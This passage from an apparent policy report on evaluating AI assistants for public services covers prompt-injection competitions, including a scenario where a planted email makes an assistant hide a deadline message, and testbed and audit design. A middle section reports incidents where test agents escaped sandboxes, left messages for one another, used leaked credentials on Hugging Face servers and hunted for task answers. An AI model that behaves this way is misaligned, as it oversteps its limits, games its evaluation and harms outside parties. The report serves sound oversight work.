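With *p* = 0.5% and *k* = 200, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. An assistant that stops 99.5% of hostile letters will therefore probably let at least one through if someone sends 200. To keep the chance of any breach below 5% over 200 letters, the attacker's success rate per letter would have to be below about 0.026%, or one in 3,900. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 11,700 independent tries with no successes.

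Real attackers read each reply and adjust the next attempt, so their attempts aren't independent. Suppose each of the first 100 letters has a 0.5% chance of success, and each of the next 100 has a 2% chance because the attacker has learned what the assistant reacts to. The chance of at least one success is then 92%, compared with 63% if the rate had stayed at 0.5% for all 200 letters. After one success, the attacker can send almost the same letter again.

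The formula can also overstate the danger. An attacker who sends the same failed letter 200 times learns very little and may never succeed. Differences between services can have the same effect. If half of all services give attackers a 1% chance per try and the other half give them none, the average is 0.5%, but 200 tries would succeed against 87% of the vulnerable services and none of the others, or 43% overall.

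An agency can partly control *k*, for example by suspending an account after several suspicious uploads or requiring a person to approve every change of bank details. Testers should include any such limits in the test and check whether an attacker can avoid them by opening more accounts.

### What two public competitions found

A fixed list of old attacks soon becomes a weak test because attackers adapt. CAISI concluded this from its early experiments on hijacking, where red teaming could still reveal weaknesses in systems that already resisted known attacks. Testers can pay people to invent new attacks, as the security company Gray Swan has done in public competitions with support from AISI and the major developers.

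*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 realistic scenarios, by chatting with an agent directly or by planting instructions in data it would read. The agents were anonymous and their tools were simulated. AI judges marked the attempts first, under a process that AISI and CAISI's predecessor coordinated, and human experts could decide appeals. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attacks, or about 3%, made an agent break its policy. But a benchmark the researchers built from the competition's attacks had a success rate of nearly 100% across all the agents and policies.

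A second competition began in late 2025 and covered only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round, which lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. AISI helped design the 41 scenarios, and CAISI contributed to the analysis methods.

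In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check an inbox for urgent messages. The attacker controls only the text of one marketing email and must get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In a benefits office, the omitted message could be about an appeal deadline.

The specification favoured the attackers by letting them see the preceding conversation and know exactly which action they had to cause. But they controlled only part of one outside source, and the agent had only one turn to act. In most scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge checked whether its final reply concealed what had happened.

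Every model was vulnerable to at least some attacks. Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of about 12,000 attempts) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of about 19,600). The chance of success also varied by scenario. Participants found a successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, but on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If all attempts against a model were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need 139 attempts for an even chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.5 and eight against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

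General ability was a poor guide to security. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on a test of hard science questions, yet attackers succeeded against Kimi K2 only 4.8% of the time. The competition tested only 13 models, so it could have missed a modest relationship between ability and security, but an agency can't assume that the most capable model on its shortlist is the safest against hostile letters.

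### How to read the competition's numbers

For most attacks, Dziemian and colleagues counted a success only if the agent also hid what it had done. A public body would probably use a wider definition, since a changed bank account is a breach even if the assistant mentions it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its headline rate. The more robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, did so in 1% to 3% of attempts.

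The published success rates are a share of all attempts, including those never submitted for marking. Participants could read the reply to an attack before deciding whether to submit it. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 12.8% of submissions but only 3.2% of all attempts. Any attack that worked but that nobody submitted counts as a failure.

The researchers call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are in a single turn, because real attackers rarely know so much about the conversation. This is reasonable for attackers of similar skill, but a criminal group with more time than the participants, or one that can send a second letter after seeing the reply to the first, could succeed more often. The team also switched off step-by-step reasoning for most models, and in a later test Kimi K2 resisted slightly more attacks with reasoning on.

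The results also show that real attacks are far from independent of one another. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Several models' failures rose steeply partway through the competition, possibly because participants had found effective methods and reused them.

The team then ran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, so an attacker could develop a method against one company's model and use it on a service that runs another's. However, attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

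The choice of test attacks therefore matters for an agency. Gray Swan published the testing software but only 95 attack texts. All of them had worked on Qwen, but none had worked on any closed model. A city that used only these to test a chatbot built on a closed model could easily get a perfect but almost meaningless result. Gray Swan offers tests with the full collection on request.

The models in these results are now old. When the team ran the collected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, 16% succeeded, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan has repeated the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection. A buyer should look for the newest round, then test the finished service with its own documents and permissions.

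### What the agreements with developers cover

CAISI and AISI also test models privately, often before release. CAISI had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public has never used, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes the British institute's parallel agreement with the company.

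In the American tests, evaluators mainly check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can measure what the model can do rather than how well its filters hide it. Some tests take place in classified settings, with experts from several government departments.

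AISI studies a wider range of subjects, including whether safeguards prevent misuse and whether people could control a model that behaved badly. Its work with Microsoft will examine how chatbots interact with users in sensitive contexts, which is closer to the concerns of a public service.

Even so, these tests provide little evidence about whether a benefits assistant is safe. A model that can't give useful information about pathogens could still send a claimant's address to a violent former partner. If the agency has limited what a model can access, one that is very good at finding software flaws might work well in a benefits office. The government tests also don't include the agency's rules, documents or case database. The hijacking research is the most useful part for a buyer. CAISI has found, for example, that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack into sending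 out login details than leading American models.

### Are voluntary agreements enough?

A developer may decline to sign an agreement or leave one. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI is too close to the companies it tests, since it describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She also objects that a review has little force if a bad result has no consequences, and that a focus on national security leaves out matters such as data privacy. She would prefer a network of research institutes with their own stable funding.

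Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which announced the company's agreements shortly before Hatheway's article appeared, argues that this kind of testing has to be collaborative. Governments have the expertise on weapons and national security, and developers know how their models work. NIST similarly says that the agreements support information-sharing and voluntary product improvements. The access is valuable, since outsiders can't test an unreleased model with its safeguards off unless the developer provides it. But this is a reason for developers to cooperate, and a law could require them to. The argument also doesn't resolve Hatheway's concern about privacy.

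Later events strengthened the criticism. The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it, as Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). By November, CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Agencies can't use its unpublished findings when choosing a model. Its annual budget of $10 million was about an eighth of AISI's. Former officials told AP that a White House office had asked staff to report to it informally. Some thought this might bring the centre more money and influence, while critics feared that officials could soften its findings.

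### Why the testbed itself needs containment

Security tests can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit software flaws to obtain a hidden answer. The models ran with reduced safeguards in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. But they could install software through an internal package service that was connected to the internet.

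According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents then exploited unknown flaws in the package service to reach the internet and left messages there for one another. Some searched outside systems for the answers to their tasks. They found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, had accidentally exposed. They used these credentials, along with further flaws, to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtain a limited amount of private data.

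The intrusion went on for days. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI's security alerts flagged the agents only on 19 July, and the company linked them to the intrusion the next day. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related fault in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but was not using it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

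The test tasks contributed to the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. Many agents already had the hidden answer and continued because they wrongly believed the marking software also checked how they had found it.

OpenAI took the main model out of use and paused some training. It now isolates risky tests more strictly from the internet and requires the reasoning of its more capable models to be monitored whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training models to stop when a task is impossible.

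AISI had its own incident the same month, when agents in ten of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI found no evidence of harm.

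Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The organisations should block internet access by default and check the sandbox before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, tell the model what it may and may not touch, and monitor it continuously so that a breach ends the test. Anthropic wrote the rules after its own models had reached real systems through a misconfigured test environment.

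Such failures in other organisations' AI may also affect public bodies. An Anthropic model in testing submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website in 2026, as Curi, Caputo and Fried report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026). The department processed none of them. The White House then said that companies must report and correct such incidents, but did not specify a penalty for not doing so.

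A testbed for benefits assistants would carry less risk than one for hacking tools, but its agents would still need to read letters, open records and send messages. The operators could give them invented claimants, a dummy mailbox and a copy of the case system with no connection to the real one. The operators would also have to check that the copy contains every record a task requires, because an agent that can't find a record there may look for it elsewhere.

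## What would a shared testbed contain, and which parts can be open?

One agency can test a benefits assistant safely with invented claimants and a copy of its case system. Agencies that want to compare their assistants also have to agree on the questions, the scoring and what happens when a supplier disputes its score. A shared testbed therefore has seven parts: tasks and data, access to the services, a program that runs the tests, scoring, secure computing, a register of results, and rules for joining and for disputing a result. Its operators can open some parts to everyone and keep others closed.

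### The seven parts

Suppose that three American states each have a chatbot for questions about food assistance (SNAP) and want to know how the three compare.

A shared testbed first needs *tasks and data*. A task might be the question "I'm 70 and on Social Security. Can I deduct my bus fare to the hospital?", with a reference answer, its source and the dates between which the answer applies. Real enquiries show how people word their questions, but they contain personal details. Invented questions avoid this but tend to be tidier.

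The level of *access* determines what testers can do. With a web browser, they can type in questions one at a time, while a programming interface (API) lets them use software to send thousands. With a full copy of the service, they can also see which documents the search found and swap one model for another.

The form of access also determines who sees the questions. If a chatbot uses a model on a company's servers, every test question reaches that company. A contract can forbid the company to keep the questions or train on them, but testers would struggle to check compliance. If the model runs on the testbed's own computers, its developer sees none of the questions, but developers of closed models rarely hand over the weights. Secret questions are therefore easiest to protect when the model is open-weight.

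A *running program* gives every service the same questions under the same conditions. AISI released one, Inspect, as open-source software in 2024. A test in Inspect has three main components. The dataset holds the questions and target answers. The *solver* sets out the steps between question and answer, such as the instructions, the tools and the number of turns. The *scorer* marks the result. To test another model, the tester changes only the model's name. Inspect logs each conversation and tool call, so someone else can trace where an answer went wrong. It can also confine an agent's actions to an isolated virtual computer.

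Models often answer the same question differently each time. If the states have 500 questions and ask each of three chatbots every question five times, the program has to run 7,500 conversations. It also has to treat awkward cases the same way for every chatbot. Suppose a chatbot fails to reply to 5% of questions and gets 90% of the others right. It scores 90% if the program ignores the missing replies and 85.5% if the program counts them as wrong.

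Inspect is a toolkit, so somebody has to install it, write the tests and connect the service. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, offers public bodies a more finished product called Litmus. An agency connects its application and runs ready-made safety and security tests, such as tests of whether it resists jailbreaks. This suits a small agency without specialist engineers, but the states would still have to write their own questions about SNAP.

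*Scoring* turns replies into results. The operators should fix the marking instructions and the exact version of any AI judge before the first service enters the testbed. Otherwise, a supplier with a bad score could reasonably suspect that the operators chose the rules afterwards.

*Secure computing* prevents test questions and personal data from leaking and keeps agents away from real systems. It requires separate storage for each supplier's model, a record of everyone who opens the questions, and no internet access beyond what a test needs.

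The *results register* lists each score with its margin of error, the date, the tester, and the versions of the service and the test. It has to include bad results, because if suppliers could withdraw them, buyers would see only the good ones and might think they were typical.

*Rules* cover who may enter, how often, and how to challenge a score. For example, if a supplier says the reference answer about bus fares is wrong, a specialist with no connection to the supplier should check it. If the supplier is right, the operators should correct the question and re-mark all three chatbots, since the other two may have lost marks for the same reason.

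### NIST's sequestered testbed

NIST has started to build most of these parts. It launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 24 July 2026 and wants to host tests as a neutral third party, according to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026). Unlike the laboratory Huang proposed, AITE gives every model the same tests.

Participants can join in two ways. A *data provider* submits a dataset that nobody else can access, together with a task to perform on it, and receives measurements of leading models in return. A *model provider* submits a model and learns how it compares with others. NIST keeps all the data sequestered.

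NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tasks, which all involve images and have little to do with the work of a benefits office. *AITE Test Results* gives the launch scores of a single model, an open-source one from autumn 2025 listed only as "Example Model 1".

| Task | Trials | Measure (lower is better) | Score and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a measurement shows one quantum dot (a tiny structure that traps electrons), two or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
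| Check whether a list of variants in a stretch of human DNA is correct | 10,000 | Average of two error rates | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Decide from three video frames whether a public safety event is happening | 3,000 | Weighted cost of false alarms and missed events | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

The intervals are useful, but they don't show whether a score is good. In the DNA task, the example model did worse than a program that always answers "correct" would. Such a program would make one kind of error every time and the other kind never, for an average error rate of 0.5.

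The quantum dot score is harder to interpret. The model gives a probability for each of the three possibilities. Suppose it always gave one third to each, and the experts' label was 1 for the right possibility and 0 for the others. The squared errors would be 4/9, 1/9 and 1/9. Their average, 0.22, would be better than the example model's 0.27, but their sum, 0.67, would be far worse. A leaderboard should therefore show a trivial strategy's score next to each model's result.

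NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases, adding very few tests and models in the first, a small number in the second and a large number in the third, with continued growth in the fourth. In the early phases it will choose data providers by how easy their tests are to add and how much impact they could have. It tests models in the order they arrive. The public leaderboard will name each model and show its scores with measures of uncertainty.

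A state could in principle submit its SNAP questions to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* and find out how leading models answer them. It should be more careful with real case files. NIST promises to protect submissions as *controlled unclassified information*, the US government's category for sensitive material that isn't secret, but the road map lists adequate security for agencies' operational data of this kind as an aim for the finished programme. NIST also warns against assuming that a model will do as well on other tasks as on the few it is tested on. AITE would score only the model, not the state's finished chatbot.

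### USAi: a shared platform with private results

Federal agencies already share a platform for trying out models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for the US government, launched USAi in August 2025 and offers it to agencies for free. Staff can use chat, coding and document-summarising tools from different developers before their agency buys anything. According to GSA, agencies can measure performance, compare the strengths and limits of different systems, and track usage and results on dashboards.

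USAi therefore has two of the seven parts, access to models and secure computing. Many of its users can try a model on tasks from their own jobs. But another agency could not repeat an informal trial in which a caseworker tries ten prompts and likes the answers.

GSA's agreement with CAISI could add the missing method. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes a memorandum, announced in March, under which CAISI will help GSA develop ways to evaluate performance, security and functionality in users' real workflows. The two agencies plan to produce guidelines for assessing a system before an agency deploys it, and tools for measuring its performance afterwards.

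Neither announcement mentions a public register of results. GSA did not respond when a reporter asked, for FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, how it currently evaluates models, what the marking scheme would look like and whether it would publish the assessments. It was also drafting a contract clause that would give the government the right to evaluate suppliers' AI. If the results stay inside the platform, a federal agency may avoid repeating another's work, but cities, states and the public can't use them.

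### A method for choosing the tests

Neither AITE nor USAi specifies which tests a state's chatbot needs, but NIST has drafted a method for choosing them. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), where *TEVV* stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, sets out four stages for building an assessment for a particular organisation. The finished assessment consists of several Events, like an athletics competition. Events and Tools together produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST published the draft in August and took comments until 6 October.

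Corporate Compliance Insights explains that an organisation begins with its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them. Only then does it decide what to measure, how to measure it and what the evidence means. The article presents this order as a defence against box-ticking, where staff can prove that they completed an assessment but not that they assessed the right risk.

A state could apply the same order to its SNAP chatbot:

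1. *Objectives.* The state wants eligible families to apply, and above all it wants the chatbot never to tell an eligible family that it doesn't qualify.
2. *What to measure.* It chooses the rate of wrong refusals, the share of people who know what to do next, and equal accuracy in English and Spanish.
3. *How to measure it.* Testers run 500 scripted conversations in each language, and 30 applicants try to complete a real task with the chatbot. The tools include a marking guide, the chatbot's logs and a short questionnaire.
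4. *What the evidence means.* The state compares the results with limits it set beforehand and decides whether to launch, repair or abandon the chatbot.

If the state had started from accuracy alone, it might have given a wrong "no" the same weight as a wrong opening time. The drawback of a tailored assessment is that a neighbouring state with different objectives will build different Events, and nobody will be able to rank the two chatbots. The three states could agree on a common set of conversations and let each add its own.

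### How leaked questions change a score

Comparison also fails if one model was trained on some of the test questions. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80%, but 200 of the 1,000 questions in a test leaked into its training data, and it answers all of those correctly. If it also gets 80% of the other 800 right, which is 640, its total is 840 and it scores 84%.

In general, if *a* is the true accuracy and *c* is the share of questions that have leaked, then

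score = *a* + *c*(1 − *a*).

Weak models gain the most from leaks. With the same 200 leaked questions, a model with a true accuracy of 50% would score 60%. Leaks can also reverse a ranking, since the contaminated model at 84% would rank above a model that scored 82% without leaks.

Testers can detect a leak by writing new questions and checking whether the score drops. Small drops take many questions to detect. With 500 new questions, the difference between the old and new scores has a 95% margin of error of about 4.2 percentage points, so a real drop from 84% to 80% could be mistaken for chance. With 2,000, the margin falls to about 2.9 points. The score may also drop because the new questions are harder, which testers can check by running both sets on an older model whose training ended before the original questions were published.

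Dalerci and colleagues combined existing public datasets with private ones of their own in MÖVE. If a model ranks much higher on the public data than on the private data, it may have seen the public questions, though the documents also differ in subject and style. Differences in rank can be large without any leak. Mistral Small 3.1, for example, ranked low on the Swiss court decisions, which are public, so contamination would have raised its rank there.

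### Four ways to protect the questions

**Hiding the whole set** is the simplest protection. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and data for AI, did this with DualChem, a benchmark it developed with CAISSI and released in October 2026. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Roughly 30 leading models averaged about 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning they learn the test rather than the skill.

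Outsiders can't check hidden questions for errors or tell whether they resemble real enquiries. If as many questions were faulty as in PubHealthBench (about 5.5%), a hidden test of 1,000 would contain about 55 faulty ones, more than enough to decide the order of two models one percentage point apart. A supplier who suspected a mistake couldn't point to it. The operators can reduce both problems by letting a few independent specialists read the questions under a confidentiality agreement.

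A supplier can learn from scores even when the questions are hidden. Suppose a supplier submits 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and advertises the best result. On 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the versions made independent mistakes, the best of the 20 would score 82.4% on average. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller, but a testbed still needs to limit entries.

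**Splitting the test set** into practice and hidden prompts lets developers study a model's failures without seeing the prompts used for grading. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how safely chatbots respond to hazardous prompts, such as those about weapons or self-harm. MLCommons divided about 24,000 prompts equally between a practice set and a hidden set, and only the hidden set counts towards the official grade. A model that does much better on the practice set than on the hidden one has probably learned the practice prompts rather than safer behaviour.

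With this method, half of the writing goes into prompts that don't affect the grade. The practice set also has to resemble the graded set to be useful, so a developer can still train a model on the style of the test. Gosciak and colleagues split their SNAP questions in a similar way.

**Writing fresh questions** limits how long a leak can matter. A question about a rule that changed last week can't have been in the training data of a model released last month. Dalerci and colleagues describe a proposal called PeerBench, in which a community would keep the test data secret, update it continuously and review new contributions, and every model would run in an identical environment.

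New questions take the most work. If a specialist and a checker each spend 20 minutes on a question, 1,000 questions take about 670 hours. Scores from different years are hard to compare unless some questions are reused, and reused questions are the most likely to leak.

**Reusing audits on protected data** spreads the work of each audit over many products. In *AI Evaluation Authorities*, Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024) describe ordinary audits as wasteful. Each of their earlier audits took several months and covered a single system once, yet the group of language models in one of them had been downloaded about 27.2 million times in a single month. The paper proposes an *evaluation authority*, a trusted organisation that turns an audit into software and runs it on every similar product.

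Their example is software that recognises the names of people, places and organisations in text. A council might use it to remove names from case files. If it often missed names common among Somali speakers, for instance, those people would lose their privacy more often than others. The developer uploads a model or chooses a public one, and the authority runs it on a protected list of names from different languages. The developer receives a report on overall performance for each language but never sees the list.

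Chadda and colleagues also want to turn failures into tests. After an AI system causes harm, the people who repair it would collect similar cases and add them to the protected data, and later versions would be tested on them. New York could have done this with the MyCity chatbot's wrong answers about housing vouchers and tips.

Aggregate results may hide how a model fails. A developer might learn that its software does badly on Somali names but not which names it missed. Chadda and colleagues accept this drawback because they want developers to fix the underlying problem instead of individual examples. Their example report also makes no recommendation, because the right model depends on how it will be used. A small agency that wants a plain yes or no would need help interpreting the report.

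For the three states, a mixture of these methods would work better than any one alone. With 1,000 questions, they could publish 300 for practice and hide 700. Each year they could retire and publish 175 hidden questions and write 175 replacements. Outsiders could then check the retired questions for mistakes, though up to four years after the questions entered use. Writing the replacements would take about 120 hours a year at the rate above.

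### When the rules are secret too

These methods hide the questions but keep the rules of the test public. The White House plans to withhold its evaluation framework as well. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Selected "trusted partners" would also get early access. On 4 August officials discussed the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Companies outside the process would not get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

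Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), it argued that the text appeared to be unclassified, because the order classifies only the method for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and officials had already shown the framework to private companies. It also argued that late disclosure would be of little use, because new models were already going through the review and California's legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal rules.

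Protect Democracy also questioned the legal basis for the government's role. In June the Commerce Department had given Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and as a result two of the company's models were suspended worldwide. A company may hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" review by a government that has recently used such powers. Allen (2026) adds in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has a record of favouring some companies over others, so the public should not have to rely on its good faith.

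TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House argued national security tests could contain classified information. One official said that even when materials are unclassified, that doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios reports that the order doesn't require the government to publish the framework.

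The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the government said it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and was withholding them all. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government withheld the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, by citing national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal and presidential deliberations. Another 28 records name trusted partners, and the government said it had drawn those names from companies' confidential customer lists. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds.

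The government has a good reason to hide the tasks that test whether a model can break into computers, since they could show an attacker which weaknesses the government worries about most. It may also have to protect customer lists. These reasons apply less clearly to the rest of the framework. Press reports cited by Protect Democracy describe a secure environment for the models, logs of who uses them and an exemption for open models. Publishing rules like these would not reveal test questions. But the full text could contain more sensitive material, which outsiders can't rule out without reading it. A judge can examine the records in private and order the release of any parts not covered by exemptions from disclosure.

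Secrecy also leaves people outside the process unable to plan. Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with other governments. The second question matters to Britain's AISI, which also tests models before release. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argued in the group's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* that a rulebook restrains companies only if outsiders know the rules. He compared this to banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation.

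A testbed for SNAP chatbots has much less reason for secrecy. Its questions concern published law, and a wrong answer harms a family rather than national security. The operators need to hide live questions to keep the scores valid, and personal details to protect the people in the files. They have no similar reason to hide how a supplier enters, what counts as a pass or who decides a dispute. The table uses this distinction to show which parts of the testbed can be open.

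| Part | Publish | Share under agreement | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and data | Practice questions, retired questions and the subjects covered | Live questions, with specialists who check them for errors | Live questions from suppliers, and personal details from everyone without a need for them |
| Access | What kind of access the testers had | A copy of the service, with the testers | Passwords and access keys |
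| Running program | Code, settings and the treatment of missing replies | Full logs, with an independent reviewer | Logs of live questions from suppliers |
| Scoring | Marking instructions, the judge's version and the score of a trivial strategy | Disputed answers, with the specialist who reviews them | Reference answers to live questions |
| Secure computing | Security rules, and incidents once staff have contained them | The detailed design, with security inspectors | Weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet |
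| Results register | Every score, with its margin, date, tester and versions | Attacks that worked, with the agency and the supplier | Personal details in replies |
| Rules | Conditions for joining, limits on entries, conflicts of interest and the disputes procedure | Confidential evidence in a dispute, with the parties and the reviewer | None of the rules |

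## Who could run the audits, and what would they need to see?

A testbed that shares live questions and full logs only with independent reviewers needs people to fill that role, and they could also audit individual services. An auditor needs four things: a *mandate* to open an examination and report on it, the *skill* to test a language model and understand the rules the model applies, *access* to the system, and *independence* from anyone a bad result would embarrass.

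### Six candidates

The agency that runs a service can read every log, knows the law behind each answer and can switch the service off, but it is judging its own work. The Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat thoroughly, but outsiders still could not check the 90% accuracy figure. New York's technology office chose a way of counting that put its chatbot's accuracy above 95%.

A government testing institute has more skill at attacking models, and developers often give it access that nobody else gets. Britain's AISI tested GOV.UK Chat by attacking it before launch, although AISI belongs to the same department as the chatbot's builders. Such institutes work mainly on national security, and their role in everyday public services is often unclear. On 8 June 2026, Germany formally decided to set one up. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues,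 2026) describes its scope as unsettled and discusses the case for making it a GmbH, a private limited company, partly because of pay. An institute that can't match AI companies' salaries will struggle to keep people who can test those companies' models.

National audit offices have the strongest mandate. The US Government Accountability Office works for Congress and the UK National Audit Office for Parliament, so the agencies they examine don't choose them. These offices are used to demanding records and checking how officials calculated a figure, but few of their staff are likely to have tested a language model. The best example of such an audit comes from New York City, where the Comptroller's staff used the technology office's own records to dispute its accuracy figure for the MyCity chatbot. However, their audit appeared more than a year after the chatbot's errors became public.

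A private assessor sees whatever its contract allows, and the organisation it examines usually pays it. Germany's TÜV organisations, which also inspect cars and lifts, have piloted a joint AI certification programme with the police of Baden-Württemberg and two other partners. ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* reports that the pilot succeeded and that regular certification will start in 2027. It describes neither the police system nor the findings, so a reader can't tell what the police force's AI had to do to pass.

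Universities, non-profits and journalists choose their own subjects and don't need permission to use a public website. When Rutgers University reviewed 56 food assistance websites, it could count the chatbots and the languages they supported, but not how often real users got a wrong answer. The Markup's reporters likewise saw only MyCity's replies, but those were enough to expose the errors.

| Candidate | Mandate | Skill | Access | Independence | Examination of a public service |
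|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency using the system | Can test at any time and stop the service | Knows the rules and the cases | Everything except the developer's secrets | None | Government Digital Service on GOV.UK Chat |
| Government testing institute | Mainly national security | Strong on models and attacks | By agreement with developers and agencies | Partial, since it answers to ministers | AISI on GOV.UK Chat |
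| Public audit office | Examines public bodies and reports publicly | Strong on records, weaker on models | The agency's records and staff | Strong | New York City Comptroller on MyCity |
| Private assessor | Set by contract | Varies, and accreditation checks part of it | Whatever the client allows | Weaker if the client pays | TÜV organisations with the Baden-Württemberg police |
| University or non-profit | None | Often strong in one field | Usually public pages only | Strong, apart from funders | Rutgers University on food assistance websites |
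| Journalists | None | Strong on finding cases and experts | Public pages and leaks | Strong | The Markup on MyCity |

None of the six is strong in every column, but they can work together. An audit office could open the examination, obtain the records, hire a university or private laboratory to run the tests, and publish the verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for auditing the leading AI developers, in which a lead auditor takes responsibility and subcontracts specialist work.

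### How a private assessor qualifies

An audit office that hires a laboratory, or a city that buys a certificate, needs evidence that the assessor is competent. In Britain that evidence usually comes from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which assesses organisations that provide services such as testing and certification.

The AI work of the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) so far concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certification body, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI), audits an organisation against that standard. UKAS assesses the certification body against another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and sends staff to watch it carry out real audits. In September 2025 UKAS reported that seven certification bodies were close to accreditation and another 12 had applied. It was observing audits in Britain,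 the United States, China and India. BSI now advertises accreditation from UKAS and from the American and Dutch accreditation bodies.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI. A council could hold one, with a risk register and a named person in charge of every system, and still run a chatbot that gets the rules on rent wrong. The council needs a laboratory to test the chatbot's answers. The relevant standard for a laboratory's competence is ISO/IEC 17025, which the Coalition for Health AI also used in its draft rules for assurance labs.

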